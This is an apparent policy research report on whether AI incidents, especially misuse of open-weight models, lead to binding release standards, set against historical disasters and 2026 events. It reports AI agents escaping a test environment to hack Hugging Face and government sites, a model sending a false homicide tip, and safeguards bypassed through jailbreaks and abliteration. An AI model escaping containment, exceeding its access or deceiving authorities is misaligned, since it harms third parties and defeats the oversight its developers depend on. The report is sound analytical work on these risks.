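| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes, an industry document | Regulator yes, independent industry body no | Partly; key rules were missing | Moderate | Leases and drilling permits | Safety management programmes | 6 |
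| Equifax, 2017 | Several bills, none agreed | Yes, the FTC | Yes | Weak | Lawsuits and settlements | Terms for Equifax alone | 22 |

Much of the difference in speed comes from whether the government already had the power to issue rules, as the nuclear and offshore cases suggested. Where Congress had to act first, the time varied from eight months to more than five years. The quickest case was the drug bill, which had already spent years in committee.

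As with the grid standards, Congress tended to put safety provisions into larger bills. The clause on new drugs went into the food and drug bill, the emissions reporting requirement into a renewal of Superfund, the toxic-waste programme, and the chemical security rules into a spending bill. The timing of such a provision depends on when the next suitable bill passes, which may have little to do with the disaster.

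A draft helped only if the people who could block it had stopped objecting. Most of the power industry supported the grid bill, and nobody in the Senate spoke against Copeland's clause on new drugs. The Equifax case shows that a dozen years of competing drafts can help very little. A draft was not strictly necessary, because after Three Mile Island the nuclear utilities designed INPO in a few months.

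Whether a company broke known rules is a poor guide to whether binding rules follow. The power companies and Equifax had both broken known rules, but Congress made the power companies' rules enforceable, while the government punished Equifax. One difference is that a power company's mistake can black out its neighbours, whereas Equifax's mistake did not expose data held by other companies. Broken rules probably matter more to whether a reform enforces old requirements, as after the blackout, or adds new ones, as after the sulfanilamide poisonings.

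The belief that one firm's accident could ruin the others helps to explain why companies organise, but not whether their organisation has any power. Nuclear utilities and chemical companies both believed this, and both set up industry-wide programmes. A regulator and an insurer backed the nuclear programme, INPO, but the chemical programme, Responsible Care, had no such backing, at least in its first decade. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition.

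The two cases with an outside attacker, chemical security and Equifax, led to the weakest results. A misuse disaster would have an attacker too, which counts against expecting it to produce release standards. But aviation security changed quickly after 11 September, so an outside attacker doesn't rule out binding rules. The difference may be that the 11 September attackers used the industry's own product, airliners. A cyberattack or a biological attack that clearly relied on an open-weight model would resemble 11 September more than the chemical case, although the government had far more power over airlines in 2001 than it has over AI developers now.

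Higher death tolls did not consistently lead to stricter rules. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to one of the strictest inspection systems in any industry. Bhopal killed thousands, though not in the United States, and its first effect on US federal law was a reporting requirement. This agrees with what Nohrstedt and colleagues found for natural disasters, but seven events are too few to confirm the pattern.

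Seven cases are also too few to separate the conditions from one another. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear among the cases. Some conditions also occur together. Industries whose accidents frighten the public tend to have licences and regulators already, so it is hard to tell whether fear or existing regulation did more to bring about new rules after Three Mile Island.

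The judgements in the table may also be biased by hindsight. It is easier to see that companies in an industry had a shared fate once they have acted together, and a draft looks closer to agreement once Congress has passed it. Someone who filled in the first six columns without knowing the outcomes might have rated Bhopal and Three Mile Island the same and expected the same result.

These seven cases give no reliable figure for how likely a disaster today is to lead to binding rules. They are not independent, because later reformers partly followed earlier examples. The commission on the oil spill recommended a copy of INPO, and NERC borrowed from the securities industry. All seven are American, and they span eighty years, during which Congress changed a great deal. The four added here are not a random sample, since each is well known enough to have its own literature, to have a law named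 after it, or to have become a standard example of Congress failing to act.

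## What have the AI incidents of 2026 led to so far?

During 2026 AI models broke into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. By early December the United States Congress had passed no law on releasing models. President Trump had signed a voluntary review scheme and a voluntary accord with six companies. The government had used a binding power against particular models once, for 18 days in June, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two developers.

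The 2026 incidents only partly test whether a misuse disaster would lead to mandatory standards. They apparently killed nobody. In the most serious one, the attackers were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, running in the developer's tests. There was no human culprit, and the model was not open-weight. These events are better evidence of how American politics reacts to a frightening AI failure than of how it would react if someone misused a downloadable model.

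### A voluntary review before release

The first response came before the worst incidents, when officials worried that new models were becoming good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump planned to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but cancelled because he disliked the text. Newsday reported that he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China and other countries. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

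The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no consequence for a model that does badly on the test.

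Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. The word "publication" clearly covers putting weights online. The scheme also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because it assumes that developers release models in stages, whereas publishing weights makes them available to everyone at once.

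Trump's June order was weaker than the Biden order it indirectly replaced. President Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. The review in the June order is optional, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is too generous in describing it as a full circle.

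The law firm Ropes & Gray took the order more seriously, arguing in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that it was voluntary in form but built significant institutions, including the classified tests. This is reasonable, because a later law could make the tests compulsory and the NSA would already have people who know how to run them. NERC's unenforceable standards had a similar use after the 2003 blackout. But outsiders could not judge how much the agencies had built. On 9 September, more than five weeks after the 60 days ran out, a coalition was still asking Trump to make the framework public, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

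### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing under the order, the administration imposed a licence requirement through a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to two new models: Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, and Mythos 5, which it had offered to selected partners.

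Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company later said researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

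Anthropic disputed that this was serious. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government did not publish evidence that would let anyone check. In the same statement, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

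The department's use of its legal powers was also new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two existing powers. One lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security. The other lets it require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill then in Congress would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

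On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

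The episode probably made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse. Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step. Refusing would have looked risky, because two weeks earlier the government had in effect shut down a competitor's product with one letter. The result was a rule that was binding in practice but unusual, because it had no published criteria and companies had to guess what would trigger a letter.

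The controls also show that a government can act quickly when it already has a power it is willing to stretch and the company involved is able to comply. Anthropic could disable its models on the day the letter arrived, but it could not have done so if it had published their weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days.

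The attackers ran on a closed model, but much of the argument that followed was about open ones. Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its claim is specific and fits how closed models behaved. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic generally refused requests about hacking, partly because the White House worried about helping foreign attackers. The episode shows that refusals can hurt defenders, but not that defenders need weights anyone can download, since a developer could lift the refusals for security staff whose identity it has checked.

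People worried about open models drew the opposite lesson. Perrigo reports a common estimate that open models were three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. On that estimate, anyone could download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards by sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. A human attacker with worse intentions would then have the abilities that OpenAI's agents had used.

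A ban on some open models was a real possibility. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was considering banning leading Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for defending against cyberattacks.

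Anthropic joined neither effort. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never called for a ban on open-weight models and wouldn't support one. But he wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to judge whether open models were riskier. His proposal was closer to a release standard than any other response to the break-in.

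All of these companies had money at stake:

- Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. If open models spread, it has more customers and depends less on a few large AI developers.
- Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers on which customers run open models as well as closed ones. Meta has published open-weight models of its own.
- OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models but have also published smaller open ones. OpenAI had just caused the incident, so supporting openness was probably also good for its reputation.
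- Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. A compulsory test would cost it something too, but a test that allowed for users stripping out safeguards would be much harder for an open model to pass.

These interests don't show who was right. Amodei's proposal would apply to Anthropic. The company had good reason to want a predictable process, because two of its models had recently been shut down under one it considered unfair. The open letter opposed a ban, and a company could sign it and still accept testing.

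Free-market advocates opposed restrictions for a different reason. The Cato Institute argued that government favouring one kind of model was the greater risk at present, because open models are cheaper, easier to adapt and harder for a government to control. Its article, which wrongly names Claude as Hugging Face's attacker, cited a January 2026 study that put open models at more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. That figure also supports the case for restrictions, since more capable open models are more useful to attackers as well as defenders.

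The companies organised within about a week of the news, which suggests they thought one firm's failure could hurt them all. Nuclear executives moved about as quickly after Three Mile Island, but they built an inspectorate to judge one another's plants. The AI companies first organised to prevent a ban and share defensive tools. Two months later, at the White House, they promised to check their own conduct.

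### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the companies took on no new legal duties. They committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outsider assesses the same controls, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

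One commitment looks like a direct response to the summer's events. Companies commit to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The commitments cover training as well as deployment, which matters because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI released them. None of the accord's four layers sets a condition for releasing a model.

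Each company in the Accord chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing, although the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord starts from a better position than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no outside checks at first. But Responsible Care covered every member of the main trade association, while the Accord has six signatories and doesn't include the Chinese developers, who publish some of the strongest open models.

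Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves. But the signatories also agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This commits nobody to anything, but a signatory that opposes legislation will find it harder to argue that the controls are unworkable after promising to adopt them.

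### The trade commission's investigation

The FTC has more power than the Accord over companies that break their promises, because it can sue them for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly claims to have safeguards it lacks may be liable. This might make the Accord partly enforceable, much as California's law requires a developer to comply with its own published framework. Nobody has tested this, and a short, general promise is harder to enforce than a detailed one.

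The inquiry began in the summer, and in October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC demanded records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. By then, OpenAI's agents had also hacked government websites. Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites, and one had sent a false tip about a homicide to law enforcement in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

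On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its planned share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The timing may have given the company more reason to cooperate than any fine would, because investors want to know about a pending investigation.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. If the FTC sued and won on that basis, developers would have a strong reason to contain their tests. But such an inquiry is likely to have limited reach, as the Equifax settlement bound only Equifax. The FTC is also looking at whether companies misled or harmed consumers, which is a different question from whether a model is safe to release.

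### Moonshot's filtered model

The clearest change in how a developer made an open model came from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about hacking from the training data and from the simulated tasks that trained the model by trial and error, while keeping general programming skills. Baptista (2026) reported this for Reuters in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and The Indian Express carried the details under the same headline.

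Moonshot tested the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without these measures. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The filtered model scored 81.0% and the other 90.5%. Moonshot used its own benchmark, and nobody outside the company had verified the results. Even by Moonshot's figures, filtering lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the model it planned to release to the public still outscored its predecessor.

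Filtering a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user can remove refusals fairly easily but has to teach the model what it never learned. How much protection filtering gives is uncertain, because someone with the weights can add the missing material, and a model that programs well may need little of it.

The company said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest limit, because it rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. If every open-weight developer followed it, open models could still become steadily more dangerous while remaining slightly behind the best closed ones. But the limit does reflect the collective-action problem that every open-weight developer faces.

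Moonshot may have acted partly because of political pressure. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that look for software flaws. Moonshot must have started filtering its data well before that draft appeared, so the draft can't have been the original reason, though the company may have expected something similar. American talk of banning Chinese models gave it another reason to look responsible.

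### What Congress might make compulsory

Several proposals in Congress would go further than the Accord. The main ones were at these stages in early December:

| Proposal | What it would make compulsory | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, June | Incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, with emergency orders to suspend a model | One of its two main authors is rewriting it |
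| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both houses |
| China FIREWALL Act, 1 October | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices or in software that agencies buy | In a House committee |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, 7 October | Federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits | Principles only, with no bill text |
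| American AI Security Act, 10 November | Review by the NSA before release | In two House committees |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the order could cover a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its release. The bill would therefore be most powerful before a model's weights are public. Its audits and assessments resemble the new Illinois law more than a release test.

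The American AI Security Act would come closer to one. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it with Mike Lawler, a Republican. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes how it would work. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

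This would be a mandatory, enforceable review, but developers could not know in advance what standard a model had to meet. The deadline is the weakest part for open models, because the developer may go ahead with the release if the government does not finish in time. The NSA could still finish reviewing a hosted model a month later and ask for changes, but an open model could not be recalled once published. The bill's summary also doesn't settle who would be responsible when someone else modifies a published model.

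Cantwell's framework is the only one of the five that would expressly apply safety standards to open-source models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write the standards, and the government and outside groups would test models against them. A committee aide said the enforcement mechanism would come later and might include civil or criminal penalties. The China FIREWALL Act also covers open weights, but as a purchasing rule that would protect government computers without affecting what an attacker could download.

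A separate proposal, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. This rule is designed for hosted models, and a developer can't shut down a model after publishing its weights. Depending on its definitions, the bill would therefore either exclude open models or implicitly ban them.

### After the elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question doesn't separate concern about AI safety from opposition to data centres, which people dislike for using electricity and water. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting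 data centres. In a September poll that asked more directly about AI, 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast.

The new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto. That would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January.

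There was also no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026). Disagreement over overriding state rules had already helped to block data-security laws before and after the Equifax breach. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules.

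In November, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, lawmakers from both parties were trying to amend the annual defence bill with provisions on chip exports to China. The bill could also have carried a safety provision, but there was apparently no comparable push to add testing requirements for models.

Supporters of regulation still had reasons for hope. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year before because the public was paying attention and states were passing laws. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and to quickly assess the causes of an AI incident so that Congress can respond. The caucus could matter in the weeks after the next incident, when members look for a bill to support.

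### Promises only, or too early to tell?

The government has taken two binding steps in 2026, the export controls and the FTC's demands, though both used powers it already had. Other events could support the pessimistic view that AI incidents lead only to promises. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of event that safety advocates had long warned about, and two months later the president endorsed self-policing. The June order is weaker support for this view than it seems, because Trump signed it before the break-in.

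The export controls fit especially poorly with the idea that harm drives regulation. They followed a report that someone had got around a model's safeguards, with no known victim. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Commerce apparently sent OpenAI no such letter. Export law deals with foreign access to technology, and OpenAI's unreleased models raised a different problem. The government seems to have acted where it had a convenient tool rather than where the damage was greatest.

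An optimist could answer that laws take years and that nobody had died. The first point is strong. By December 2026, the break-in had been public for less than five months. In the historical cases where Congress had to act first, the fastest law took eight months. If Congress took as long as it did after the 2003 blackout, a law would arrive in the summer of 2028. The lack of a statute by December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that one won't come.

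The absence of deaths is a weaker explanation for the limited response to the AI incidents, because Three Mile Island killed nobody and still led to stricter safety standards. But the nuclear industry already had a licensing agency, and an accident at one nuclear company was more likely to hurt the others. AI developers faced a possible ban on some open models and a short-lived licence requirement, neither of which threatened the whole industry for long.

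What the companies have already agreed to is a better guide than the speed of Congress, since the grid law passed on a text that the power industry had accepted. The six signatories of the Accord have accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and have said these might one day become law. Of the six, only Anthropic is on record here as asking for government tests before release. If Congress wrote the Accord into law unchanged, each company would have to hire an auditor but would still decide for itself whether to publish its weights.

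## What kind of open-model disaster would lead to release standards?

Most attacks involving an open-weight model would probably not lead to a release standard, because governments usually have easier responses, such as punishing the attacker, protecting likely targets, watching suspects more closely or banning a foreign product. A release standard becomes likely only when people can trace the harm to a developer's decision to publish the weights and can see how a rule would have changed that decision.

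### Six tests for an incident

Six conditions would make a release standard much more likely:

1. The harm is severe and the public can see it.
2. Investigators can prove that the attacker used a particular model.
3. They can also show that the attacker would have failed, or done much less harm, without it.
4. The model has an identifiable developer.
5. A release rule would have prevented the harm.
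6. The regulator has power over the developer.

These conditions come from comparing past disasters with the way open models work. They are not an established theory, and a frightened legislature might act even if an incident meets only some of them.

The American state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That is a fair guide to severity, but visibility probably matters as much. Fifty deaths in one city on one day would fill the news for weeks, while the theft of a billion dollars in small amounts from a million people might not. The Equifax breach had a similar problem, because its harm was spread across many people.

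Open weights make it harder to prove that an attacker used a model. Police can ask the developer of a hosted model for records of accounts and conversations, but someone can run a downloaded model without leaving a record outside their own computer. Investigators would have to seize the computer before the attacker wiped it, get a confession, or recognise signs of the model in what the attacker left behind. If the attacker rented computing power, the rental company would know who paid for the chips but perhaps not which model ran on them.

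Investigations may also take longer than politicians are willing to wait. Between June 2025 and April 2026 the research organisation RAND ran seven crisis games about a Chinese campaign that exploited unrest over AI and escalated to physical attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players, acting as policymakers, struggled to identify those responsible in time to respond usefully. Tracing a downloaded model is a different problem but is unlikely to be quicker.

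Congress sometimes acts after an attack before investigators have identified who was responsible. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. In June 2002, Congress tightened controls on laboratories holding dangerous pathogens, six years before the FBI publicly named its suspect. But everyone knew from the start that the weapon was anthrax. After an attack planned with a downloaded model, it might be unclear whether AI had played any part.

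Showing that the model made a difference is harder still. Researchers call the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it "marginal risk." Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that estimating marginal risk requires an agreed baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A developer accused after an attack would argue that textbooks and rival models contained the same information, and might be right.

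Most open-weight models have a known developer, but other people modify them. One common modification is "abliteration", finding the patterns in the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests and cancelling them. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, reported in October 2026 that an abliterated version of a new model appears online in less than three days on average, compared with more than 24 days in 2024, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that in late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

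After an attack using an open model whose refusals had been removed, the original developer, the person who removed them and the website that hosted the altered copy could all blame one another. Legislators might find the website the easiest to regulate. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that Tech Against Terrorism has argued for stronger controls on how people test and distribute open models, rather than a ban.

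A release rule would have prevented the harm only if it covered the model, the tests detected the dangerous ability, and the attacker had no good substitute. Tests can miss dangerous abilities. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Developers lack an agreed standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Investigators of an AI disaster, unlike those of the 2003 blackout, would probably have no list of broken rules to make enforceable, unless the developer had violated its own published framework.

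### How much does AI help attackers?

The evidence is strongest for fraud and hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 independent experts, says criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, although there is little systematic data on how much harm this does. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use general-purpose models in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report came out in February 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face gave a much clearer demonstration.

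For biological weapons, there are test results but no known attack. The same report says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices. Zhang describes a test that OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that publishing the model could add to the biological capabilities already available, and published it anyway.

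A good score on such a test does not mean that a novice could carry out an attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, points out that an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and skills learned mainly by practice. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says that American officials greatly overestimated terrorists' ability to make such weapons after 11 September, and that terrorists managed to make only crude ones. But it says AI and synthetic biology will probably change this.

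Terrorists use AI for ordinary violence. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to deploy captured weapons, improve explosives and study failed attacks. "AI gives you accuracy", a former commander told Juelich. She thinks none of these cases has reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. Former members may overstate or misremember how much a tool helped, but most claims on this subject have weaker evidence behind them.

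Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with an attack or a plot. The organization's director, Adam Hadley, links more than 70 deaths to these cases, according to ENTER.CO. The deaths are only associated with AI use, so the figure doesn't show how many would have been avoided without it. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but expects few sophisticated new attacks. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and terrorists have little reason to abandon methods that work.

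Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) reach a similar view in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They divide the expected harm from terrorism into three factors: how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two. They are less sure about damage, because planning does not remove the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack. They judge only the direction of each change, not its size.

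These sources contain hardly any evidence that terrorists use open-weight models in particular. Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make, and three in five failed. Open and closed models scored about the same until someone removed an open model's safeguards. One Meta model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after abliteration, a method of removing safeguards. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models, according to CBS News.

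This absence is weak evidence that terrorists avoid open models, because the use of such models is so hard to detect. But terrorists may also have little need for them. Boko Haram's members mostly described using the leading commercial systems, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed in 2026 that the safeguards on those systems can fail. GAO investigators asked the four most popular American chatbots to help plan an attack, and all four refused at first. Once the investigators got around the refusals, each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours that the GAO considered viable, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so their viability is the investigators' judgement.

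### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

The Belfer Center at Harvard published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues, on 15 October 2026. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone wrong and works backwards to the likely causes. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

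In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper thinks a major attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The paper uses the same threshold for a major attack as the American state laws. Casper considers the safeguards on a carefully run closed model very effective, though not perfect. Open models have far fewer reliable safeguards, and he estimates that removing them or strengthening a model's harmful abilities would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

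Casper would not give a date, but said there were credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He was most specific about hacking. Open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, so he expected an open model to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He predicted a period of disruption but doubted it would last forever. Moonshot's decision to filter hacking material out of its latest model might delay this slightly.

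His prediction about the type of model is plausible, but it is so broad that it excludes only closed models with good safeguards. The difference between the two types he names is crucial for release standards. If an attacker used a badly protected hosted model, the obvious remedy would be better filters and monitoring, which the company could add the same week. Only an attack with an open model would lead people to ask whether the developer should have published the model.

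The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but the next AI-assisted mass killing may well involve none of these. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article co-written by a military analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that AI is most likely to help terrorists with conventional attacks. Juelich, one of the pre-mortem's authors, gathered her own evidence mainly on conventional weapons.

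### Five incidents compared

The table rates five kinds of incident on the conditions that depend on the kind of attack. The other two conditions, whether the developer is identifiable and whether it is within reach, depend mostly on the model, so they appear only in the last row. All the ratings are judgements.

| Incident | Severe and visible? | Can investigators prove that a model was used? | Did it make a difference? | Would a release rule have helped? | Likeliest response |
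|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Yes, but perhaps slowly | Only if they catch the attacker | Plausibly, for a novice | Yes, if tests detected the ability | Controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers, then release standards |
| Cyberattack on hospitals or power | Yes | Sometimes | Plausibly, if the attack was unusually large or fast | Partly | Security duties for operators, and release standards |
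| Mass fraud | Severe, but spread thinly | In some cases | Usually by making fraud cheaper | Hardly | Duties on banks and websites, and liability |
| Conventional attack planned with AI | Yes | Often, if police seize the attacker's devices | Usually doubtful | Hardly | Surveillance duties, rules on filters and liability |
| Any of these with a Chinese model | As above | As above | As above | Only if it bound the Chinese developer | Import ban |

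A biological attack would make the strongest case for release standards. People fear epidemics, developers already test whether their models help with biological weapons, and the American AI Security Act would add a government check. If investigators showed that a novice had made a pathogen using a model that anyone could download, legislators would find it hard to leave the next release decision to the developer.

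Proof that an open model contributed to an outbreak might not arrive for years. An outbreak can look natural at first, and scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. Instead of release standards, legislators could also require screening of people who try to buy the necessary materials. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a hypothetical company that develops a dangerous open-weight model because its leaders think existing defences, including such screening, will stop any attacker. After an attack, making screening compulsory would be attractive because it would cover every attacker, whichever model they had used. The same report warns that AI might also help people design pathogens that screening misses, which would be a reason to adopt both remedies.

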